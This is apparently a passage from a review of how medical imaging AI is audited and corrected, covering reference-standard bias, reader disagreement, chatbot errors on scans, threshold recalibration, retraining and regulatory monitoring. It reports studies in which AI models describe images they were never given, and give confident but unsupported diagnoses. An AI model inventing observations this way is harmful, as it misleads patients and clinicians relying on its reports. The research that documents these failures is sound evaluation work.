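To correct a model's score, an auditor has to recheck some of the cases where the model and the label agree. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, worked out how to do this with random samples. In their invented example, they divide 3,000 specimens into four groups and recheck 200 from each with a perfect test.

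| New test | Established test | Specimens | Share of sample with the disease | Estimated number with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 1,800 | 95% | 1,710 |
| Positive | Negative | 600 | 40% | 240 |
| Negative | Positive | 200 | 15% | 30 |
| Negative | Negative | 400 | 15% | 60 |

The new test detects an estimated 1,950 of 2,040 diseased specimens, a sensitivity of 95.6%. Its sensitivity is 90% when measured against the established test alone, and correcting results only where the two tests disagree would raise that to 98.6%. Hawkins and colleagues calculate that their 800 rechecks give the same precision as about 1,450 rechecks of specimens chosen without regard to the groups.

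Auditors of imaging AI can use the same calculation, with the model as the new test and the label as the established one. The recheck should be a blinded second read, with scans from all four groups mixed together.

The samples must be larger when a disease is rare. In the worked example with repeated errors, 557 scans are labeled diseased and also classified as diseased by the model, but 152 of them are actually healthy. A random sample of 200 of these scans would contain about 55 of the healthy ones, enough to reveal the problem. Another 8,884 scans are both labeled and classified as healthy, but only 40 of them show the disease. A sample of 200 from this group has about a 40% chance of containing none of the 40, in which case the auditor would estimate the sensitivity at 90% instead of 83%.

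If auditors rechecked 2,000 scans sampled from this group and every scan in the other three, the estimate would usually fall between 79% and 87%. They could get by with fewer readings by sampling more heavily from scans with scores just below the threshold, where missed disease is probably more common. They would then have to give each of those scans less weight in the calculation to compensate.

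### Cases with no single right answer

These calculations assume that the recheck gives the right answer, but experts disagree about some images. Zhang and colleagues give the example of severe short-sightedness, in which wasting around the optic nerve can be a stage between a normal eye and a diseased one. Ophthalmologists have trouble agreeing whether to label such an eye normal or diseased. They also disagree about whether some photographs are clear enough to grade.

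The simplest way to combine several readings is a majority vote. If three readers each have an 80% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But on a difficult image, voting can make the label worse. If each reader has only a 30% chance of noticing a tiny lesion, a majority will notice it only 22% of the time.

In adjudication, readers first grade the image separately, then discuss their differences until they agree. This gives a reader who saw a lesion the others missed a chance to show it to them. In 2018, Jonathan Krause and colleagues at Google had a panel of three retina specialists grade eye photographs for diabetic disease this way. However, a senior or confident reader may persuade colleagues who were right. Keeping the separate grades lets an auditor see how often readers changed their grades after discussion and whether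 they usually followed the same person.

If the panel cannot agree, forcing a yes-or-no label hides the uncertainty. Bernhardt and colleagues used data that included X-rays with a negative final label even though some radiologists had marked signs of pneumonia. In their simulation, a new reader had a 33% chance of calling such an X-ray positive. Auditors can keep a probability like this as the label, or report the model's performance on disputed images separately. Leaving the images out would raise most models' scores, as it probably did in the study of neck fractures. When a test gives unclear results, the FDA suggests calculating performance twice, once with those results as positive and once as negative. Auditors could do the same with unclear labels to see how much a model's score depends on them.

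A biopsy, an operation or later scans can settle some disputes that a panel cannot. But doctors seldom take a biopsy unless they suspect disease, so a test set limited to biopsied patients would leave out most healthy people and most unnoticed cancers. The hip-fracture audit avoided this problem by combining surgical records with follow-up.

Follow-up cannot always show what was present on the day of the scan. A cancer found two years later may have been there but invisible, or may not have existed yet. A reader who knows where the tumour later appeared may also see a sign on the old scan that no reader could reasonably have noticed at the time. It is therefore useful to record separately whether the patient had the disease and whether readers could see it on the image.

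### Recurrences missing from a cancer registry

Follow-up records can also be wrong. *Longitudinal Language-Model Reasoning Enables Automated Labeling of Lung Cancer Recurrence* (Hoelzle, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model that searches doctors' notes, rather than images, for signs that lung cancer has returned after surgery. The reference standard came from hospital cancer registries, whose staff record diagnoses and recurrences by hand.

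In the main analysis of 398 patients, the model produced 134 apparent false positives. A computer scientist and an analyst traced each one to the note the model had quoted and found 38 clear model errors, including two invented recurrences and eight real events assigned the wrong date. A chest radiologist then reviewed the other 96, using all the available scans, or the medical history if there were no scans.

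| Cause of the apparent false positive | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong registry entry | 64 | 48% |
| Model error | 38 | 28% |
| Limitation of the study, such as gaps in the model's instructions or duplicate records | 32 | 24% |

The 48% is much higher than the 9% in the worked example. The registry often left out real recurrences, and each one the model found was counted as a false positive. The 134 cases came from two runs, one on hospital notes and one on clinic notes, so some missing recurrences may have been counted twice.

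After the team corrected the registry labels, the model's F1 score for detecting which patients had a recurrence from hospital notes rose from 72.9% to 84.6%. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. The new score has the bias of discrepant analysis, because the study describes reviewing only the cases where the model and the registry disagreed. Both the registry staff and the model depended on what doctors had written down, so they could easily have missed the same recurrences.

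The radiologist also had reason to expect real recurrences, because in all 96 cases the model had reported one and its evidence had seemed plausible. The same radiologist had helped define recurrence for the study and write the model's instructions. Nobody checked the scans for the 39 apparent false negatives. The model had marked 22 of those as suspicious, a category for cases with worrying signs but no confirmation.

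The hospitals can still correct the 64 registry errors. To estimate the model's accuracy, the team would also need a radiologist to review a random sample of the patients for whom the model and the registry agreed, without seeing the model's output or the registry entry.

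## 2025 to 2026: reviewing the errors of general-purpose models

Patients and doctors can now upload a scan to a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and ask what it shows. These general-purpose models process images and text together and are not designed for one particular diagnosis.

Auditors can't examine a general-purpose model's training data, because developers do not publish it. Maiter and colleagues could suggest that a nodule detector raised false alarms because its training set lacked other lung diseases, but outsiders can't check a chatbot this way. They also can't rule out that the test images were in its training data. The input now includes a question, so a change of wording can change the answer. The model also returns written reasoning instead of a score, and auditors may be tempted to accept its explanation as the cause of an error.

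The models also change quickly. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, found that GPT-5 diagnosed 30% of 50 hard cases correctly, compared with 45% for trainees and 83% for radiologists. Two months later, CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) reported 51% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reported that the best models were nearly as accurate as the radiologists in a 2026 version with 200 cases. The gap was wider on a score that deducts points for confident errors. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

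As of early December 2026, no published error review seems to cover Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. *Sage-Med* (2026) reports an average of 51.24% for GPT-6.2 Sol on private tests from several hospitals, but an average does not show which errors the model made.

### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) at Stanford found in *MIRAGE* that AI models interpreted scans they had never received. They wrote 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" and sent them without an image to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described visual details more than 60% of the time without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image was missing. The researchers call these descriptions mirages. When they added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate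 rose to between 90% and 100% for most models.

The team also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. Its answers more often gave diseases, including heart attacks and melanomas, than normal results. The prompt falsely stated that one image was attached, so this test resembles a failed upload more than a user forgetting to upload an image. Answers from the models' public chat websites mentioned missing images more often than answers from the programming interfaces the team used, but not when the prompt mentioned an attachment.

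*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers an explanation. Training data always pair a question with a matching image, so a model never learns what to do without one. If the question alone often predicts the answer, a model can ignore the image and still do almost as well in training. Models built for medicine have the same weakness. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), most of the models tested did not reliably choose "none of the above" when the mammogram was blank, missing or replaced by an unrelated photograph.

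A model's written reasoning is weak evidence of what it used, because models can produce mirages, plausible descriptions of images they haven't used. In *Diagnostic performance of large language models on the NEJM image challenge*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) read the explanations for 12 wrong answers by OpenAI's o4-mini-high and attributed 10 to faulty logic rather than misread input. Some of those 10 could still have been failures to read the image.

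### What a blank-image test measures

In a blank-image test, researchers repeat a benchmark with the images removed or blacked out. If accuracy barely drops, the text was enough to answer most questions, and a high benchmark score is poor evidence that a model can read images. Asadi and colleagues define the mirage score as a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them. The mirage score averaged 70% to 80% across four models and six benchmarks, three of them medical.

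This score can be misleading because it includes lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 80% of the time with images and guesses without them has a mirage score of 63%, even if all its skill comes from the images. On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 was right 43.8% of the time without images and 61.5% with them, a mirage score of 71%. Subtracting the 20% expected by chance from both accuracies lowers the score to 57%. The study also states that every model gained less from the images than it achieved without them. By the study's own counts, this is false for Gemini 3 Pro, which answered 32% of the MicroVQA questions correctly without images and 69% with them, a gain of 37 points.

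The team trained a small text-only model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On unseen questions from the same benchmark, it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in how the questions and answers were written, so a high score on this benchmark does not show that a model can read X-rays.

A blank-image test measures whether the questions need the image, not whether the model can use it. Zhou and colleagues gave o4-mini-high 200 picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It answered 94% correctly with both text and image, 92.5% with the text alone and 91.5% with the image alone. Either input alone was nearly enough, though the model may have memorised some of the quizzes, which are public. Other benchmarks do need their images, such as GMAI-MMBench, where accuracy with black images stayed close to the 23.8% expected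 from guessing (*Adapt or Calibrate?*, 2026).

Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without seeing the image. This left 240 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions. But with five options per question, three models guessing independently would remove about half of the questions (1 − 0.8³ = 49%), even if the text contained no clues to the answers. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining questions, which is worse than guessing, because the filter had kept only questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image. The researchers therefore recommend using the filtered scores only to compare the models used in the filtering.

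Models can also fall back on a default answer when the image is removed. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked models whether particular findings were present and replaced the X-rays with random noise. For three models that normally used the X-rays, every answer they then gave was "no", so they kept 25% to 41% of their correct answers.

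The team learned more by swapping in another patient's X-ray. The correct answer stays the same if both X-rays have the same label for the finding, and changes if the labels are opposite. The table covers only questions the system answered correctly with the original X-ray.

| System | Input | Answers changed, same label | Answers changed, opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med-7B | X-ray and question | 0% | 0% |
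| Mistral-Small-4-119B | X-ray and question | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | X-ray and question | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | X-ray and question | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | X-ray and question | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| RAD-DINO | X-ray only | 17.7% | 59.5% |

LLaVA-Med answered yes to every question, whatever the X-ray showed. Mistral's answers changed about as often when the label stayed the same as when it changed. The other three chatbots used the X-rays but kept about half of their correct answers when the label was reversed. Even RAD-DINO, which had no question text to rely on, kept 40%, so difficult images or wrong labels must explain some of the unchanged answers. Many of the labels came from the MIMIC-CXR collection, whose errors Rafferty and Rajan documented. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

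### A stroke test without the companion image

Diffusion MRI measures how freely water moves in the brain. A fresh stroke restricts this movement and looks bright, but old damage and artefacts can look bright too. Radiologists therefore also check the ADC map, an image calculated from the same scan. A fresh stroke is usually dark on this map, while old damage usually is not.

Gökçen, Kuşdoğan and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-5 in Detecting and Localizing Acute Ischemic Stroke*, gave GPT-5 four diffusion slices from each of 220 patients, without the ADC maps. Half had a stroke, and the rest had similar symptoms without one. GPT-5 flagged all 110 stroke patients and 18 of the other 110. The team sorted the 18 false positives into four overlapping categories.

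| Category | Reports |
|---|---|
| Artefact or normal signal mistaken for a stroke | 13 (72%) |
| Old damage mistaken for a fresh stroke | 5 (28%) |
| Terms or statements that the images could not support | 14 (78%) |
| Invented cause or overly definite diagnosis | 7 (39%) |

Only the top two categories describe what GPT-5 confused with a stroke. In 12 of the 13 artefact cases, the bright area was at the back of the skull, where diffusion MRI often produces artefacts. The ADC map would probably have ruled out a stroke in many of these cases and in some of those with old damage. The radiologist and neurologist who set the reference standard had the maps, other MRI images and the patient's symptoms, so their task was easier than GPT-5's.

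The prompt may have contributed to the errors. It included the instruction "Do not perform image quality analyses during evaluation", although recognising an artefact partly requires judging image quality. It also requested a radiology report, which normally covers bleeding and swelling. Six of the 18 reports commented on such features, although diffusion images alone cannot confirm them or rule them out. The reports should have included this limitation, but the test design encouraged GPT-5 to fill in the usual headings. Two reports did make the diagnosis conditional on an ADC map, but the study still counted both as false positives.

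All 14 reports in the largest category used the term "restricted diffusion", a finding that requires an ADC map to confirm. The team categorised only the false positives, so readers can't tell whether GPT-5 used the term as often when it was right.

Reviewers could rerun the 18 cases and a sample of correctly answered ones with ADC maps and without the instruction on image quality, to see how many of the errors came from the test rather than the model. The maps might not help every model. Gökçen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which ChatGPT-4o received both images and had a specificity of 3.6%, though with different patients and a different prompt.

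GPT-5's perfect sensitivity is also less impressive than it looks, because two doctors who knew the diagnosis chose the slices that showed each stroke most clearly. If the same error rates applied to all 990 eligible patients, 11% of whom had a stroke, GPT-5 would raise about 144 false alarms and 110 correct ones.

### ClinEdge

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 32 real patient cases, most of them orthopaedic. An orthopaedic surgeon graded the answers against what had happened to each patient, and 19 physicians reviewed the grades. Only 47 of the 224 answers (21%) passed. Each system passed between five and eight cases, and on 11 cases all seven failed.

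The surgeon's notes yielded 18 failure modes, which the researchers sorted into five families.

| Family | Failure modes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the image | 5 | Reports one fracture and misses another on the same X-ray |
| Diagnosis and treatment | 6 | Recommends surgery for a patient who does not need it |
| Combining image and history | 2 | Follows a misleading history instead of the X-ray |
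| Consistency | 4 | Gives different answers to the same case on different dates |
| Question format | 1 | Passes a case as a multiple-choice question but fails it as an open one |

The catalogue does not record how often each failure occurred. Some entries, such as "wrong diagnosis", describe a result without the conditions that produced it, so they do not help a reviewer predict the next error. Missed second injuries are a more useful category because a reviewer can test for them on new X-rays. The researchers suggest measuring the share of all findings in an image that a system reports.

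Experts chose each case for a feature they expected to make the systems fail, so the 21% pass rate does not estimate how often the systems fail in everyday use. No doctors took the same test, so it is unclear how hard the cases are for people. The researchers used the public consumer versions, which patients use but which have hidden settings that the vendor can change. The surgeon who led the grading had also written the cases. Technical failures left four of Perplexity's answers ungraded, including one where the X-ray did not upload, but the totals appear to count all four as failed.

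Six patients appeared twice, once with an open question and once with a multiple-choice question. In 16 of the 42 paired verdicts, a system passed one version and failed the other. The researchers conclude that the format caused this, but one patient with a worn neck accounts for six of the 16 differences. They also ran each version only once, and their notes record systems changing their answers to the same question. In the stroke study, GPT-5 changed its verdict on 2 of 34 cases when the team repeated the test. Running each version several times would show how much of the variation is due to format.

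The two formats also had different standards. The system could pass an open question by mentioning every reasonable treatment, but on a multiple-choice question it had to pick one. The options could also help the system by suggesting an injury it had missed.

### How to read a shared failure

Seven systems that each fail most cases will fail some of the same ones by chance. Multiplying the failure rates of the seven systems in ClinEdge gives a 19% chance that all of them fail a given case, or about six of the 32 cases. All seven actually failed 11, including two from one patient who appeared in both formats. In nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most systems chose the same wrong option, but the researchers had taken several of the wrong options from the systems' own open answers, which made agreement more likely.

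*Synthetic CT as a First Safeguard for Choosing Medical VLMs* (2026) also found shared errors. Four models all missed the lung nodule in 50.5% of cases, compared with 38.4% expected if their errors were independent. A majority vote can't correct a case that all the models get wrong.

A reviewer can narrow down the cause with a blinded second read by several doctors, who see only what the systems received.

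| Cause of the shared failure | What the doctors are likely to do | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical mimic | Many make the same mistake | Surgery, biopsy or later scans support the key |
| Common gap in training | Most answer correctly | The systems fail on new cases with the same feature, and a specially trained network does better |
| Wrong answer key | Most agree with the systems | The patient's records contradict the key |
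| Missing information | They disagree or ask for another image | The systems answer correctly once they have it |

For *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (2026), the dermatologist Magnus Lynch gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 photographs of 200 skin lesions. They correctly diagnosed 84 and 85 of them. A network with a 2015 design, which Lynch had trained further on public skin images, correctly diagnosed 125. Both chatbots mistook one melanoma for a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless warty growth, and said the patient could be discharged. The older network recognised the melanoma. Biopsies had confirmed every diagnosis, so the labels are probably correct. The older network's higher score suggests that the photographs contained information the chatbots did not use, which points to a gap in their training. However, the network's training images may have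 resembled the test images, which would have given it an advantage.

Missing information could explain one of the ClinEdge failures. All seven systems missed a second hip fracture that the study calls "occult", a word radiologists often use for a fracture that does not show on an X-ray. The answer key is based on the patient's whole course of treatment, so a later scan or operation may have revealed the fracture. If doctors who see only the X-ray also miss it, the failure is weak evidence of how well the systems read images.

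In another case, a 73-year-old woman fell three years after a knee replacement, and her knee became painful and swollen. Most systems diagnosed a fracture around the implant, but some placed it in the thigh bone and others in the shin bone. They may have inferred the fracture from the history, since an overlooked fracture, or something that looked like one, would more likely have led them to the same spot. A reviewer could test this by running the case again with an X-ray of a healthy knee replacement.

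## 2022 to 2026: relabelling, retraining or narrowing the use

Even when reviewers know why a group of errors occurs, the wrong remedy can make the model worse. In the worked example of 10,000 scans, 80% of the apparent false negatives were healthy scans wrongly labelled as diseased. A developer who added all the apparent false negatives to the training set as missed disease would teach the model to flag healthy patients.

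### Matching the remedy to the cause

In the last stage of the medical algorithmic audit, called reflection, the auditors decide what to do about the errors. Liu and colleagues list separate actions for developers and users. Developers can retrain the model, move its threshold, or change the workflow or the intended use. Hospitals can add human checks, change how staff take and process images, limit the model's use or withdraw it. The table matches these actions to the causes of error.

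| Cause of the errors | Remedy | What the developer can do | What the hospital can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Correct the labels and score the model again | Relabel the training and test sets | Relabel its own test set |
| Damaged or misrouted images | Repair the path from scanner to model | Correct the software's image processing, or make it reject unsuitable images | Correct scanner settings, headers and routing rules |
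| Too few examples of a disease or mimic | Retrain with more of them | Add cases, or give existing ones more weight | Supply cases |
| A shortcut | Break its link with the disease | Rebalance the training data and retrain | Remove avoidable clues, for example by standardising where staff place letter markers |
| Scores too high or too low at one site | Move the threshold | Calculate a new threshold | Supply local images and test the result |
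| Errors concentrated in a recognisable group of patients | Add human checks or exclude the group | Change the intended use | Send these patients' images straight to a doctor |
| Frequent or dangerous errors with no adequate remedy | Withdraw the model | Stop supplying it | Stop using it |

Checking the labels and the image path first makes sense because a fault in either can look like a fault in the model. Hospitals can also look for differences in the image path before those differences cause errors. British breast screening services regularly X-ray a standard test object for quality control. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) used the resulting images to look for differences in how mammography machines across the UK acquire and process images.

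### Moving the threshold

A new threshold helps if the model ranks patients well but its scores are too high or too low at a particular hospital, as happened with the hip-fracture model at Stanford. It can't separate a disease from a condition that looks like it if the model gives both the same score.

*Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), by the Royal College of Radiologists, describes a case in which researchers ran a commercial breast screening product on stored mammograms from a Scottish screening service. At the manufacturer's threshold, the product would have recalled almost half of the women for further tests, while the first human reader recalled about 5%.

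The manufacturer then calculated a single local threshold. With that threshold, the product's monthly recall rate rose from between 8% and 13% to between 24% and 39% when the service upgraded the software on its mammography machines. The first reader's rate hardly changed, so a change in the patients is unlikely to explain the rise. The manufacturer had to set a higher threshold for images taken after the upgrade than for those taken before it. The table shows the effect on 45,444 screenings that the manufacturer had not used to set the thresholds.

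| | Manufacturer's threshold | Two local thresholds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 21,929 (48.3%) | 5,896 (13.0%) | 16,033 fewer |
| Cancers flagged, of 303 found at screening | 298 | 277 | 21 fewer |
| False positives | 21,631 | 5,619 | 16,012 fewer |

On average, the change avoided about 760 false positives for each extra cancer missed (16,012 ÷ 21). Raising the threshold further would usually avoid fewer false positives per missed cancer, because the remaining flagged images look more suspicious.

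The count of 21 missed cancers could overstate or understate the harm from the new thresholds. Human readers had found all 303 cancers, so a service that kept its human readers would probably still catch many of the 21. But the false positives include women who developed cancer before their next screening. The new thresholds still flagged 47 of these women. The old, lower threshold must have flagged the same 47 and probably others, whose warnings the change removed.

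The College attributes the recall rate of nearly 50% to the software upgrade, but about four-fifths of the mammograms used to calculate that rate dated from before the upgrade. The College also reports that recalibration brought the recall rate into line with clinical expectations. The recalibrated rate of 13.0% was still more than twice the first reader's 5.4%.

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), Kelly, Wilson and colleagues ran Google's system on 9,266 mammograms from 12 working London sites without letting it influence care. They had set the threshold with images from 2016, and raised it after about two weeks because the system was flagging too many women for recall.

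| | AI recall rate before | AI recall rate after | First reader before | First reader after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 6.7% | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 10% | 5.3% | 4.7% |

The system's AUC was 0.98 in both the older images and the new ones, so it still ranked patients well and the threshold was the main problem. The size of the improvement is less certain, because recall rates varied from week to week. The whole trial also included only 73 cancers, too few to measure how many more the new threshold would miss. A team that adjusts the threshold by recall rate alone can measure the benefit within days, but some missed cancers take years to appear.

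Thresholds from published studies may not transfer well to other hospitals. According to *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, a 2026 study, most evaluations have tested one program at one site with one make of machine.

### Retraining on local data

A team in Adelaide tested a public breast-cancer model from New York University on mammograms from South Australia, then retrained it on local images. Condon, Trinh and colleagues (2025) summarise the work in a model card (a short standard description of a model) titled *NYU Breast Cancer Screening Classifier (NYU1/NYU2) retrained on BreastScreen SA data*. One version of the model uses only the mammograms, and the other also uses heatmaps of suspicious areas from a separate network. The table gives the AUCs from the team's 2021 results on a test set of 1,003 women, 469 of whom had cancer.

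| Version | In New York | In Adelaide, unchanged | In Adelaide, trained from scratch | In Adelaide, retrained from the New York weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 0.830 | 0.758 | 0.658 | 0.824 |
| Images and heatmaps | 0.886 | 0.845 | 0.859 | 0.863 |

Retraining recovered most of what the images-only version had lost, but only when it started from the New York weights. Training from scratch on the smaller local collection gave a much worse model. The version with heatmaps gained only 0.018, and starting from the New York weights made little difference to it. But its heatmaps came from a network that the New York team had trained on areas outlined by hand, so it benefited from that team's work even when trained from scratch.

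Part of the original drop in performance occurred because the local images were larger than those from New York. Shrinking them improved performance without changing the model.

Even the best retrained version was not good enough to read mammograms on its own. At a threshold that caught more than 90% of the cancers, its specificity was 59.9%, so it would wrongly flag about 400 of every 1,000 women without cancer.

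Another Australian study, *Evaluating Recalibrating AI Models for Breast Cancer Diagnosis in a New Context* (2024), retrained four mammography models, and all four improved. The AUC of one rose from 0.824 to 0.883 on all cases, and from 0.865 to 0.910 on cases where readers largely agreed. Even before retraining, that model did better on the cases where readers largely agreed, probably because those cases were easier or had more accurate labels.

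Developers can also use hard negative mining, which adds healthy areas that the model wrongly flagged to the training set with the correct label. *Generalization of Deep Learning in Digital Pathology*, a 2022 study, combined this method with local training images for a model that detects breast cancer in microscope slides of lymph nodes. The AUC rose significantly for nodes from the armpit, but not for sentinel nodes, the first ones that a tumour drains into. The model did not become significantly better at locating individual deposits of cancer in either type. The test sets were small, so the study could have missed a real improvement.

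### Updates that move the errors

An update can improve a model's average performance without reducing the errors that matter most, as Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. They ran two versions of Transpara, a commercial product that scores mammograms from 1 to 10, on 117,709 Norwegian screenings. Radiologists had found 737 cancers at these screenings, and another 200, called interval cancers, were diagnosed before the next screening.

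| Version that gave the cancer the highest score | Cancers found at screening | Interval cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 631 | 66 |
| New version only | 58 | 23 |
| Old version only | 11 | 24 |
| Neither | 37 | 87 |

The new version gave the highest score to 47 more of the cancers that radiologists had found, but to one fewer of the interval cancers. At this threshold, the update would therefore not have improved a product meant to catch cancers that radiologists overlook. The rise in AUC for all cancers combined, from 0.908 to 0.928, does not show this. The new version also gave the highest score to more of the healthy women whom radiologists had recalled (31%, up from 25%).

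The new version gave the highest score to 23 of the 110 interval cancers that the old version had scored lower, but it missed 24 of the 90 that the old version had caught. A developer who retested only the old version's misses would have seen the 23 gains and concluded that the new version was better. A retest therefore has to include cases that the model previously got right.

Repeated fixes can also overfit the model to the audit set, so that it improves on those cases but not on new patients. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, all with a true sensitivity of 85%, and tests each on the same 200 patients with the disease. If the versions made their errors independently, the best of them would score about 90% by chance. In practice their errors would overlap, so the false gain would be smaller. Developers can avoid this by setting aside cases that nobody uses until they have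 chosen the final version. They also cannot test the fix on cases they have added to the training set.

### Human checks, exclusion and withdrawal

Liu and colleagues accept that a model with known errors can stay in use if harm is very unlikely or if a person can easily prevent it. A doctor could check every output, or only those for patient groups in which the model does badly.

However, a doctor and a model can overlook the same thing. Mohammad Hossein Mehrizi, who studies how radiologists work with AI, warned about this at a congress covered in AuntMinnieEurope's *When AI and radiologists miss the same thing* (2026). At the same congress, the radiologist Paul Yi recommended "forcing functions", which warn users when they cannot trust an output. These can work only if the software detects such cases, for example from the patient's age or a metal implant.

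Human checks also take time. Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing one of the two human readers with AI and having other readers settle disagreements. Ordinary readings fell by 46%, but decisions on disagreements rose by 60%.

Excluding a group works only if staff or software can recognise its members before the model runs. A hospital can exclude children by their date of birth, but nobody knows which patients have subtle fractures until someone has read the X-ray.

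Liu and colleagues warn that exclusion could create a two-tier health system in which some groups receive worse care. Whether it does depends on what the excluded patients get instead. If software moves urgent scans to the front of a reading list, a patient outside its intended use may wait behind everyone it flags, including those flagged by mistake.

The College illustrates this with a hypothetical case. A hospital uses software to move abnormal head CTs up the reading list, but the product is not approved for children. A child with a brain haemorrhage has a scan. The radiographer notices the abnormality but does not alert anyone, assuming the software will. The scan stays in its ordinary place in the list, and the radiologist reads it several hours later. The hospital keeps the software for adults and changes its system to put every child's head CT at the top of the reading list.

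This remedy gives the excluded children faster care than most adults, so exclusion doesn't have to mean worse service. It works if a hospital scans few children, but a children's hospital could not put everyone first. The College also cites a 2022 warning from the American College of Radiology about software that missed a haemorrhage in a child. The College cites a study in which suitability for children was unclear for 41% of devices, and advises hospitals to get written confirmation from the vendor.

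If no other remedy is adequate, the hospital can withdraw the model. Liu and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on a "hard stop", a minimum level of performance below which the hospital immediately stops using the model. This makes the decision easier under pressure, but a hard stop based on few cases can be triggered by chance. Suppose the minimum sensitivity is 85%, the true sensitivity is 90%, and the hospital sees 20 patients with the disease each month. The measured sensitivity would fall below the minimum in about 13% of months.

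Withdrawing a model can also harm patients if it was catching disease that doctors missed, so Liu and colleagues advise weighing that harm against the harm of continued use. Stogiannos and colleagues add that the hospital must deal safely with any patient data stored in the tool and cut off the vendor's access to new data.

### The College's guidance on monitoring

The Royal College of Radiologists published its guidance in March 2026 for British radiology and cancer departments that already use imaging AI. The College asks each department to put one person in charge of monitoring and to follow four steps.

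The department first lists its AI products, with the current version and year of installation of each. UK law already requires such a list for software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, such as X-rays and CT, and the College suggests including other AI devices. The department then decides what to monitor under three headings: people (whether staff use the product as intended), process (whether the product receives all the relevant images and returns results promptly) and product (whether its findings are accurate).

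In the third step, the department collects data. It compares the product's output with a reference standard, ideally pathology results or the patient's final outcome, and tracks how often the product and the radiologists disagree. It also looks for patterns in the errors, differences between scanners and changes in the patients. In the fourth step, it acts on problems by contacting the vendor, discussing errors at staff meetings, reporting incidents and sharing the findings with other hospitals.

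The College gives an example protocol for auditing a pneumothorax detector. The department first runs the software in shadow mode, so that clinicians do not see its results, and repeats the audit once the software is in use. In the simple version, staff review every X-ray that the software flagged. This gives the positive predictive value but does not reveal missed cases. In the detailed version, a program searches the reports for pneumothorax, and radiologists review each X-ray on which the report and the software disagree. The department then calculates

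enhanced detection rate = extra cases found by the software ÷ all confirmed cases

If the software flagged five pneumothoraces that the reports had missed, out of 100 confirmed, the rate would be 5%. The true rate may be lower, because radiologists review only the cases where the report and the software disagree, so they do not count any pneumothorax that both missed.

The College suggests that a rise in disagreements from 3% to 8% over two audits could prompt a closer review. Such a rise could easily be due to chance if each audit covered 100 cases, but chance would be a very unlikely explanation if each covered 1,000. Disagreements may become less common once radiologists can see the software's output, because some of them defer to it. A fall after the shadow period is therefore weak evidence that the software has improved.

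In another of the College's cases, a department received a new version of an AI tool for measuring lung nodules and compared it with the old version on the same CT scans. The nodule counts differed in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured size changed enough to alter the follow-up plan.

The comparison shows that the update mattered, but not which version was right. To find out, radiologists would have to measure a sample of the nodules themselves. A department can prepare for updates by saving the current version's results on a fixed set of scans, then running each new version on the same scans.

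### Rules for changing a model and reporting faults

In the United States, developers can get approval for some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), published that August. A plan has three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
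- an assessment of their benefits and risks

The FDA reviews the plan with the device's application. The developer can then make the listed changes without a new application for each one. For example, the maker of a pneumothorax detector could plan to retrain it on more images that show skin folds and specify the sensitivity and specificity that the new version must reach.

Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that a developer may still need a new submission for some changes, including those outside the plan and new versions that fail its tests. For example, extending the detector to children would be outside a plan that covered only adults. The guidance is not binding, but section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act provides a legal basis for the plans.

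Other US guidance is unfinished. The FDA's guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use has been a draft since January 2025. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency aims to complete it in the 2027 fiscal year and also plans draft guidance on generative AI. In August 2026, the FDA asked for public comments on how to evaluate and monitor generative AI devices, two of the topics in its discussion paper (FDA, 2026).

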